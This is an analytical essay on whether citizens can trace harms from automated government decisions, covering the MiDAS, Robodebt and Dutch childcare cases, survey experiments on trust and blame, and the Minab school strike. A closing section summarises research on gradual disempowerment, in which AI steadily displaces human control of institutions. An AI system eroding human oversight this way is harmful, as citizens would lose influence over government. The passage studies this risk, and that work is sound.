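Michigan automated its unemployment insurance when the state was short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes unemployment above 15%, a $3.8 billion debt to the federal government, and auditors' complaints that the agency had not been collecting fraud penalties. In 2011 the agency and its contractors began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went into service in October 2013 under Governor Rick Snyder, a Republican.

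The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) describes how the system worked. If the software flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or failure to return the form, led to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to object before the finding became final. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit. Michigan also made much the same mistake as the other government by averaging wages, though over three months rather than a year. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals in one large batch of cases to this practice.

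Many people didn't notice the accusation when the agency made it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) sets out the claims of Teddy Broe, who collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014, the agency decided he had been ineligible and posted the notice to an online account he no longer used. With penalties and interest, the bill came to more than $8,000. Broe appealed in April 2015, and the agency seized his tax refunds in May. It reversed its decision in November and later returned the money.

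Lawyers who saw many such clients recognised the pattern first. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported that the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group in Detroit, helped bring a federal lawsuit in April 2015, 18 months after the launch. The backlog of appeals peaked that month at more than 26,000 cases, according to FOX 17 (2016). The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August, and in November the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

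Establishing how often the system had been wrong took another two years. The well-known error rate of 93% comes from the first review. Michigan Building Trades (2017), a union newspaper, reports 20,965 wrong fraud findings out of 22,427. The final review was larger and separated cases the computer had decided alone from those that also involved staff. The table uses figures from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017); the numbers of reversals were calculated from its rounded percentages.

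| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

This is consistent with the agency's usual estimate that errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, since some people had more than one case. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Adding staff clearly helped, but the staff still endorsed thousands of false accusations.

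### A name at the bottom of the letter

Michigan's fraud notices carried the words "authorized by" above the name of Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. But Moffett-Massey had taken the job in April 2014, six months after MiDAS went into service, and another official, Clay Tierney, had led the project. A third, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody listened, though the court could not tell whether he had told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both.

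Moffett-Massey had the authority to change the system, and when federal officials warned her in September 2015 that a computer could not decide fraud cases, she disputed it. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reports that the agency had reassigned its director to special projects. In 2021 the district court allowed claimants to continue their case against Moffett-Massey and Geskey, but in 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave both officials immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that the procedures in the remaining claims were unlawful. The litigation against them therefore ended without a decision on whether they had directed the design of the forms, which a voter might have wanted to know.

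It is also unclear which elected politicians were responsible. In 2016 Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* blamed Governor Snyder and his appointees. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), published under Snyder's Democratic successor, Gretchen Whitmer, referred to "Snyder-era technology". A month later, the agency's director said in the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) that the system dated from 2010, when another Democrat, Jennifer Granholm, was governor. The court record dates the request for bids to between 2008 and 2011, so planning probably began before Snyder took office. But the system went into service under Snyder and ran for nearly two years before the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions.

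Whitmer's administration also contributed to the delay. In October 2021 the state was still arguing before the Michigan Supreme Court that the victims could not sue it for damages. It lost in July 2022 and agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after the launch. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The settlement covered only those who had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves.

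### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays in advance an allowance towards parents' childcare costs, and can later reclaim it. The office read a 2005 law as requiring parents to return the whole allowance if they could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

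In 2013, after news that organised groups had been claiming Dutch benefits for people living in Bulgaria, politicians demanded a tougher response to fraud. The tax office set up a team to investigate childcare agencies it suspected of helping parents cheat. It also began using a risk model that had learned from past applications which characteristics were associated with errors. The model scored each new application, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the model's use of nationality as a risk factor had been unlawful and discriminatory.

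The computer is less to blame here than in the other two cases. The model helped choose whom to investigate, but people decided to treat all the customers of a suspect agency as possible fraudsters, and the repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. An early estimate was that 26,000 parents were affected, but the authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000 as victims.

Parents noticed the loss at once, but most had no way of knowing that others were in the same position. An exception was a group in Eindhoven whose allowances the tax office stopped in 2014. They all used the same childminding agency, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer married to the agency's owner, took up their cases. Arnold called this kind of contact proximity. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 that the tax office had treated 232 of these families with disproportionate harshness. An official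 advisory committee found similar treatment in many other investigations in March 2020.

In between, the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered much of the story, and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, whose Christian Democrats were one of the governing parties, pressed ministers for documents. Parents who obtained their own files found whole pages blacked out. A tax office lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had warned her superiors in 2017 that the treatment of the Eindhoven parents was unlawful, but parliament did not learn of this until 2020.

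A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It had questioned Prime Minister Mark Rutte and several current and former ministers. It criticised the cabinet, the tax office, parliament and the courts. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax office, had already resigned in December 2019. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party on January 14, 2021. The cabinet resigned the next day. Eric Wiebes, the economics minister, who had previously run the tax office, left immediately, while the others stayed on as caretakers. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

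### Elections came before the explanations

In each place, an important election took place after the harm began but before an official body established its common cause. The delays in the table are counted from the start of the harm given above, although some Australians received debts during trials in 2015 and some Dutch parents faced total repayment before 2014.

| Case | Harm begins | Official finding of a common cause | Delay | Election in between |
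|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | September 2016 | November 2019 | 3 years 2 months | May 2019: the governing coalition won |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | August 2017 for one group, March 2020 more widely | About 3 years, then about 6 | March 2017: Rutte's party lost seats but remained the largest |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | November 2015 | 2 years 1 month | November 2014: Snyder won |

Earlier findings might not have changed any of these election results. Snyder won by about 128,000 votes, roughly three times the number of people MiDAS falsely accused in total, and many of those accusations came after the election. The Australian election is harder to dismiss because the people who later received refunds made up about 2% of the electorate, the result was close, and the press had been reporting the errors for more than two years. But ministers could still point to the ombudsman's report,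 and people who believed their debts were genuine had no reason to punish anybody.

Someone who pays a false debt notices losing the money but may not realise that anyone has done anything wrong. The royal commission was sure that some Australians paid money they did not owe because they could not prove that they did not owe it. Their notices did not explain the calculation, so they had little chance of spotting the mistake. People can more easily recognise a false accusation of fraud, because they know whether they meant to cheat.

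### What happened to the governing parties

The Dutch election of March 2021 is the closest thing to a direct test, because it came two months after the cabinet resigned over the scandal. Rutte's party, the VVD, went from 33 seats to 34. The other three governing parties had mixed results, and together the four went from 76 seats to 78. They formed the next government, again under Rutte. Labour, whose leader had resigned, stayed at nine seats.

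This does not show that voters failed to trace the harm. The pandemic dominated the campaign, and people may have blamed Rutte but still preferred him to manage it. They also had few alternatives, since parties in both government and opposition had supported a hard line on fraud. The victims were too few to matter much on their own. A seat took about 69,500 votes, and 26,000 parents voting together would have cast less than half that number.

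Voters did reward one of the people who had exposed the scandal. Omtzigt received about 342,000 personal votes in 2021, although his party, the Christian Democrats, lost four seats. In 2023 he led a new party, which won 20 seats. But Leijten's Socialist Party lost five seats in 2021, and Omtzigt was also known for other causes, so the votes are at best a rough measure of gratitude for exposing the scandal.

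In Australia, the governing coalition lost the election of May 2022. Labor had promised a royal commission into Robodebt, which made the issue more visible to voters than it had been in 2019. But inflation was rising, Morrison was very unpopular, and independents who campaigned mainly on climate and integrity took several of the coalition's safest seats, so nobody can tell from the national result how much Robodebt affected the vote.

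By-elections in two former Robodebt ministers' seats the following year came closer to a vote on their records, and the results went in opposite directions. Labor won Tudge's old seat of Aston in April 2023, the first time in more than a century that an Australian government had taken a seat from the opposition at a by-election. In July, eight days after the royal commission published its report, voters in Robert's old seat of Fadden swung nearly three points towards his party. Neither man was on the ballot, and Tudge had left amid other controversies, so the comparison is weak. Still, if the report had angered people enough to change many votes, Fadden was an obvious place to see it.

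The Republicans' loss of Michigan's governorship to Gretchen Whitmer in 2018 is very weak evidence that voters blamed them for MiDAS. Term limits barred Snyder from running again, and the poisoning of Flint's water supply was a far more prominent charge against his administration.

### Why these were favourable cases

The harm was about as easy to trace as the harm from an automated decision can be. The losses were large and fell on identifiable people, who usually received a letter or online notice from a government agency demanding a stated sum. They could take that notice to a lawyer, which nobody could do if a harm had no identifiable victim. The sum could also be checked, because payslips could show what someone had earned in a given fortnight and the law set out what that person was entitled to. A court could therefore declare the agency's method wrong.

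Even so, individual remedies helped conceal the common cause. The Australian agency chose to erase Masterton's debt rather than defend its method. In Michigan, the agency had been considering Grant Bauserman's case since December 2014. He filed a class action on September 9, 2015, and 21 days later the agency declared its own decisions "null and void." The people with the strongest reason to ask how a mistake happened are less likely to keep asking once their own cases are corrected, and people with identical debts never hear about the corrections. Bauserman's suit survived because he could still seek damages for having lost his money without a hearing.

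The officials named in reports were mostly civil servants, partly because inquiries and courts ask who wrote a misleading document or approved a form, and that person is seldom a politician. Politicians' responsibility often lay in earlier demands for savings or a tougher line on fraud, which broke no law and which many voters supported at the time. If Bertelli and Van Ryzin's experiments are a guide, long inquiries that name administrators may reduce the electoral penalty for politicians even as they establish the facts.

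These three cases also make tracing look more likely to succeed than it generally is. They are famous because lawyers, journalists and legislators eventually established what had happened. An automated system whose errors were smaller, or whose victims never discussed their cases with each other, would not have led to an inquiry, and nobody knows how many such systems there have been.

### The school in Minab

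A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab shows that people can know about a harm without knowing what part AI played in it. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a military system that uses AI and is made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit the school and killed about 120 children.

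Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that commanders ignored, and excessive reliance on AI. These explanations could all be true. A system working from an old record could recommend as a target a building that had since become a school, and an officer could approve it too quickly because the system had recommended it. But the reports do not establish that this happened. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

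Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a human makes the final decision. Amodei also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If that is right, even the head of the company that built the model could not trace its part in the decision.

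The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the war began and three weeks after the midterm elections. The military holds the evidence, and the families who lost children cannot vote in the United States or easily take its government to court. American voters could judge the president who took the country to war without resolving the technical dispute, but they could not yet tell whether a decision to rely on AI had contributed to the children's deaths, or who had made it.

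## How do citizens respond when they learn that government has delegated decisions to AI?

AI that helps decide who receives a benefit attracts much less attention than Maven, which newspapers wrote about because it was part of a war. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024 about eight uses of AI. It found that 93% had heard of driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life, and 90% of facial recognition in policing. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, although it was already in use. People seem to learn about government AI mostly from the news rather than from their own dealings with government.

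Yet 59% said they were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, up from 44% two years earlier. Many of them had apparently only just heard about it. In Arnold's terms, they were an inattentive public, with no settled view until somebody raised the subject.

Government Transformation's *Majority of UK adults unaware of how government uses AI, research finds* reports that 75% of 1,000 UK adults in a smaller 2026 survey could not name a single way in which government uses AI. Appian, which sells automation software, commissioned the survey, and it is harder to think of an example than to recognise one from a list. Some government uses of AI also give the public nothing to notice, such as when a civil servant uses a chatbot to tidy up a memo. Public sector workers in the same research described 45% of government AI projects as experiments or standalone tools separate from the main work of the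 service.

It is much less clear whether people can tell when AI has affected them personally. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers how often Americans think they interact with AI. The Next Web (2026) reports, using Pew's figures, that many people used products with AI features without identifying them as AI tools, including smartwatches (37%) and smart speakers (35%). AI may be even harder to notice in a benefit decision, because the applicant may see only a refusal letter, while the owner of a smartwatch can at least see the device.

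No survey appears to have compared people's beliefs about whether AI handled their case with the agency's records. Without those records, researchers can't tell whether someone who says AI wasn't involved is right or just unaware of it. Americans do seem to want to be told. In August 2026, about three-quarters said employers, companies and schools should disclose when they use AI to judge people, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

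### Three problems of delegation

AI delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that people previously handled. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people in the United Kingdom react to a description of it, because surveys of awareness cannot show how people would react if they knew more.

The experiment is based on principal-agent theory, which concerns what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because the builder knows more about building and the homeowner cannot watch all day. Voters have the same problem with politicians, and politicians have it with officials. Biased data or a badly specified objective can also lead an AI system away from what government wanted, even though the system has no intent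 to cheat.

Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions in delegating government decisions to AI. Assessability is whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Even trained administrators may be unable to explain the output of a complex model. Dependency is whether government can take the task back. If an agency dismisses the staff who did the work, it loses their knowledge, and taking the task back becomes slow and expensive. Contestability is whether people can challenge a decision and get it changed, which takes more than a formal right of appeal. An official who must approve hundreds of cases a day will probably approve whatever the system recommends.

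When nobody can assess an AI system, voters find it harder to trace a decision back to government policy, because even the agency cannot say why it refused a claim. When decisions are hard to contest, voters also lose the appeals and court cases that helped expose the false debts in Australia and Michigan. Dependency on the system can leave voters without a remedy even if they correctly identify the government responsible, because they could vote it out and its successor would still have nobody who knew how to do the work.

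### What people read

Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online survey panel, and matched the sample to the UK population by sex, age and political affiliation. Before collecting the data, they preregistered their hypotheses, analysis and standards for success. They excluded three people who failed both attention checks, leaving 1,198.

Each participant read one scenario about tax administration, one about welfare applications and one about bail, in random order. Each scenario came in five versions, and the researchers chose the version at random each time. In the human version of the tax scenario, trained officials checked returns by hand, sometimes made mistakes and took a long time to pay refunds. In the benefits version, an AI system checked each return in seconds, caught errors such as misplaced decimal points, and saved money. The other three versions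 described the same benefits and then added a problem:

- **Dependency:** The tax office had laid off many of its auditors. When the AI made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, nobody had the expertise to find the cause, and going back to human checks was hardly possible.
- **Contestability:** An official still had to sign every assessment but had no time to review most of them. The AI also carried out the first review of any objection, and taxpayers had to file a lawsuit to get a human one.
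- **Assessability:** The manufacturer refused to disclose the system's data or rules, and even the tax office was unsure how it worked. Critics suspected that it favoured wealthy taxpayers.

The other scenarios followed the same pattern. In the welfare scenario, AI cut a wait of four to six weeks to a few days. In the bail scenario, it gave each defendant a risk score. In the dependency version of the bail scenario, judges deferred to the scores, and new judges learned mainly how to interpret them.

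Participants had to stay on each scenario for at least 30 seconds. They then rated two statements about trust in government and two about loss of control, such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". They also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount.

### Higher trust, less control

The table shows the average ratings across all three scenarios, on scales from 1 to 7. The trust ratings for the last three versions were calculated from the published model.

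| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits and weak contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Compared with the human version, the benefits version raised trust by 0.50 points (95% interval 0.40 to 0.62) and the feeling of losing control by 0.36 points (0.24 to 0.48). These effects are moderate, at about 0.36 and 0.25 standard deviations. People trusted a more efficient government more but felt they had less control over it.

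Adding a problem to the text reversed the gain in trust. Trust was 0.45 to 0.55 points lower than after the human version. The feeling of losing control was 1.22 to 1.29 points higher, or more than 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. After reading about dependency, 82% of people scored above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale, compared with 45% after the human version.

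Their support for government use of AI changed as well. After reading about human officials, 45% wanted the state to use more AI. After reading the benefits version, 23% did, perhaps because the state in that scenario already used as much as they wanted. After reading the three versions with problems, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less.

A preliminary test with another 301 people suggests why good news about AI reduced people's sense of control. Those who read the benefits version agreed more strongly that government could no longer function effectively without AI. The increase was 0.81 points, about half the 1.57-point increase from the dependency version. The benefits version did not mention layoffs or lost expertise, so people apparently inferred some dependence.

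Wuttke and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they describe them as robust in all three policy areas. In the welfare scenario, the falls in trust from dependency (0.24) and weak contestability (0.20) were not statistically significant, and neither was the increase in the feeling of losing control from the benefits version. The analysis of each policy area used only a third of the responses, so these results do not show that people think differently about welfare. But the evidence is weaker for welfare than for tax, and people have the most to lose from a wrong decision about welfare.

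It is also unclear how much of the change was due to AI. The human version described slow, error-prone officials, and people might have trusted government just as much if it had hired more staff and paid refunds faster. The versions with problems described a government that had dismissed its experts, ignored mistakes or left people with no realistic way to appeal. A human bureaucracy can do all of these things, but no version described one that did. Some of the language was also strong, and one version of the tax scenario ended by calling the system "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Agreeing that the country is losing control of government decisions is a small step for someone who has just imagined a tax office controlled by its software.

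The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a warning than of what they would notice on their own. In a real tax office with the same problems, taxpayers would see a faster refund, but nobody would tell them about the auditors who used to work there.

### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues argue that AI in government could undermine itself through what they call "failure by success". In their account, an agency introduces AI for a routine task and the service improves. People approve, so the agency gives AI more to do and employs fewer people who could do the work without it. The savings are easy to see, while the damage to oversight and human expertise builds up less visibly. As AI spreads, people become more aware of this harm and lose trust in the government that allowed it.

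The experiment supports part of this argument. People responded well to the benefits, and they responded badly to the problems even when they read about both together. However, the experiment did not follow anyone from early success to later disillusionment. Different versions of the scenario stood in for these stages, and participants read them within a few minutes. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios only approximate the awareness they expect people to have in future.

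Wider use of AI could make people less aware of it, so the assumption that it will make them more aware is the weakest step in the argument. People may stop noticing an AI system that has processed everyone's tax return for ten years, as Rendleman and Yoder suggested they do with tax credits. Younger taxpayers would have no memory of human auditors to compare it with. Government could then become dependent on AI without losing public trust, until a failure was large enough for people to notice.

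A government could also respond to early complaints by fixing the problems. It might keep enough trained staff to take over from the system, or let people appeal quickly to a human. The risk the argument describes depends on what agencies do with their savings, so it should be greater in agencies that adopt AI to cut staff.

### Who gets the blame?

Citizens' awareness of AI affects elections mainly if they hold somebody responsible when it goes wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) illustrates how hard it can be to assign responsibility, using the example of a bank where an employee and an AI model have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer followed the workflow, the supplier says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance department cannot find one decisive action that caused the harm. The same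 could easily happen in a benefits office.

Experiments disagree about whether using AI reduces the blame citizens place on public bodies. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, report a preregistered experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. But Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government less for administrative errors if AI had made the decision or assisted with it.

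The type of mistake may explain the difference. People might forgive a computer's miscalculation more readily than discrimination, which they may see as the fault of whoever allowed it. The Dutch respondents had also lived through the childcare benefits scandal, so they had good reason to distrust a public body that blamed its software. There is little direct evidence for either explanation, because the experiments differed in country, type of mistake and wording.

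Findings also conflict on officials who take advice from an algorithm. In American experiments in 2021 and 2022, people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone or after advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the first study, of 2,765 people, those who read that the judge had followed the algorithm's advice blamed the judge slightly more than those who read that the judge had decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but that did not reduce their blame of the judge. In a follow-up with about 1,400 people, the difference was smaller and no longer significant. The extra blame seems to arise partly because some people thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgement.

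*The algorithm let them do it* found the opposite in scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. People held a biased decision-maker less responsible when AI had contributed to the decision. In both sets of results, though, advice from an algorithm affected the human's share of blame about as much as advice from another person did. Whether advice from either source reduces blame may depend on the job. People may expect a judge in particular to decide independently.

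Rules that require a human to approve each decision could make this worse for junior staff. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules shift responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline workers, who have little influence over a system's design or purpose. Leaders can praise the algorithm for outperforming people and then, if someone criticises it, point out that a person checks every decision. The American insurer UnitedHealth has used this kind of defence. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit by families who say that the insurer's algorithm wrongly denied care to Medicare patients. The company replied that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers had made all the decisions.

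### Suppliers, machines and politicians

An agency may escape some blame by buying its algorithm from an outside supplier. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that people assigned more responsibility for discrimination when the algorithm was developed in-house than when an outside organisation developed it. An outside supplier may obscure the agency's role, much as banks obscured the government's role in student loans. This gives agencies a reason to outsource, even though their own staff may find it easier to inspect and correct a system they built themselves.

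The supplier seems to attract blame once people know it exists. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to the scenario lowered the responsibility assigned to the person using the system but barely changed the AI's ratings. These scenarios were not about government, however, and voters cannot vote against a software company they blame.

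People also blame the AI itself. Killoran and Park argue that when nobody can see how a system works, blame is more likely to land on the AI than on the institutions behind it. That would help a minister who wanted to avoid questions. However, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people who stressed the AI's role in a decision also tended to blame its developers more. Killoran and Park think complaints about the AI can be useful. For example, when a patient says a doctor could not override the system, investigators can ask who took that power away from the doctor.

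Politicians are largely missing from these experiments, although they are the only people involved whom voters can remove directly. The closest evidence comes from research on public services without AI. In *Responsibility, Rewards, and Sanctions for Public Service Delivery Outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,277 people in Germany and found that they held the unit providing a service more responsible for its performance than the mayor. The mayor's share of the responsibility rose when the service improved. If people judge services that use AI the same way, a mayor could get some credit for faster permits while the permit office is blamed for errors.

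Contracting out may also shield politicians from blame. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, with 3,600 participants, found that people blamed politicians less for a failure when a private firm had provided the service. The original English experiment had not found this. If a politician buys an AI system from a private company, both the official in charge and the supplier might therefore shield the politician from blame, but researchers would need to test that combination directly.

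### From a scenario to an election

Because researchers assign the scenarios at random, these experiments can show that a particular description changes people's answers. They also show that a politician or agency cannot assume the public will accept "the computer did it" as an excuse. They are much less useful for predicting votes, because researchers tell participants that a mistake happened, that an algorithm was involved and which organisation used it, while actual voters would have to trace most of this themselves and may know none of it.

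Suppose, for illustration, that a real tax office became dependent on AI and that people who heard about it lost 0.51 points of trust, as in the experiment. If only 18% heard about it, the average fall across the population would be:

0.18 × 0.51 = 0.09

This would be hard to detect on a seven-point scale. An opponent who publicized the problem could increase the share of citizens who heard about it, but they would hear the opponent's account alongside many others and would not be required to spend 30 seconds on it.

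Lower trust or more blame does not necessarily change how people vote. The researchers who studied the drunk-driving case also asked people whether they would vote for the judge, since many American states elect judges. The judge's use of the algorithm had no detectable effect on their answers, even in the study where it slightly increased blame.

Elections also add party loyalty, which most of these scenarios leave out. In a campaign, the opposition might say ministers had handed decisions to a machine nobody could question, while the government pointed to shorter waits and said officials were still in charge. Democrats and Republicans would probably blame each other's politicians for a failed AI system, as they did over the insurance credits, especially if they could not check which account was true.

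## Could citizens trace a gradual loss of human control to permissive decisions about AI?

An AI system that fails gives political parties something to argue about, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose control of their institutions even though AI systems mostly do what people ask. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the human participation on which those institutions depended. It could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden leap in AI capabilities. It would take a long series of permissive decisions, such as laws, approvals, purchases and failures to regulate, that allow people to hand tasks over to AI. Voters who wanted to hold somebody responsible would have to trace the loss back to those decisions.

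### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments and economies serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, whatever happens at the next election. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter even more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a country without it.

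Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens in several ways. Most governments are funded largely by taxes on their citizens' work. If AI systems came to do most of that work, tax revenue would come from the profits the systems generated, and governments would have less to gain from good schools. The paper compares this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Governments also rely on police and soldiers, who come from the population and sometimes refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number needed. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

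The milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, would look like good government. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing law. Elections would continue, but votes would have less and less effect. In the extreme outcome, governments would stop serving people at all, and people might struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy was very rich.

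Kulveit and colleagues give two main reasons why people might not stop a gradual loss of human control. Companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't. And a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would protect people who had lost their wages, but they would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

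### What is forecast and what has happened

The gradual loss of human control to AI is mostly a forecast. No country runs on AI labour, so Kulveit and colleagues rely on history and analogy for their account of the state. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped make states more responsive. So far, people have observed delegation, as in the benefit systems of Australia and Michigan, and companies lobbying over the rules for AI. Neither shows that voters have lost influence over government as a whole.

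One trend behind the forecast, a fall in labour's share of income, may have begun. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output stayed around 60% for over a century. By a different measure, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026) reports that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This fits the forecast, but labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and workers can receive less of the national income without losing any say in government.

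The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and remained one, although its government never stopped needing its citizens, who still pay heavy taxes. Retired people are a harder case for the theory. Few of them work or could fight in a war, yet older Americans successfully defended Social Security by organising and voting, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour a government doesn't need. But retirees live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A country that needed hardly anyone's work would be different, and since none exists, we can't observe how well votes would protect people there.

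Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their view, anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain separately why each of these would fail. By this standard, Kulveit and colleagues have made a plausible case that human influence could shrink, but they have much less support for the claim that the loss would be effectively irreversible, which is what would make it a catastrophe.

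Another objection is that people could use AI to protect themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in response to the paper that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make individual AI systems do what their users intended. A citizen with a loyal and very capable AI adviser could ask it whether a new law would weaken citizens' influence, and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that loyal systems are not enough, since each could follow its instructions while competition pushed the whole society in a direction nobody had chosen. For example, a company's loyal adviser might correctly tell it to replace its staff with AI before a rival replaced theirs. The main dispute is probably over whether citizens' advisers could help them coordinate against such pressures, which nobody has tested on anything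 like the necessary scale.

### A loss without an event

A worker who loses a job to AI will certainly notice, and Arnold gave job loss as an example of an effect that people can hardly miss. Losing influence over government is much harder to notice because people receive no bill or other direct sign of it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town council used to change 20 of every 100 planning decisions that residents objected to, and that it changes 15 once an AI system summarises the objections. A resident who loses can't tell whether the original letter would have persuaded a planner, and most objectors lost before the AI system too. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a researcher would need records of about 900 of these decisions from before the system was introduced and 900 from after. A small town might take decades to produce that many, and the quality of the objections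 might have changed in the meantime.

People might see only the improvements at first. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes how agencies make faster decisions and hospitals receive fuller discharge summaries while people gradually lose the ability to explain or challenge the work. The loss becomes visible when a caseworker can't tell an applicant why the agency refused a claim. It also builds up, because each task people hand over removes a chance to practise the judgement they would need to supervise the next one. Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it explains how the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe could go unnoticed for a long time.

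The order of events therefore resembles the Social Security increase of 1972, when larger payments arrived before the election and higher taxes after it. Somebody chose those dates, but with AI the benefits may come first without anyone planning it, because faster service is the reason for adopting the system and the loss of expertise takes years.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest warning signs that researchers could measure, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in forming policy, and how much democratic procedures still change outcomes. They admit such measures have no obvious baseline. Laws were becoming more complicated long before AI, and political scientists already disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have.

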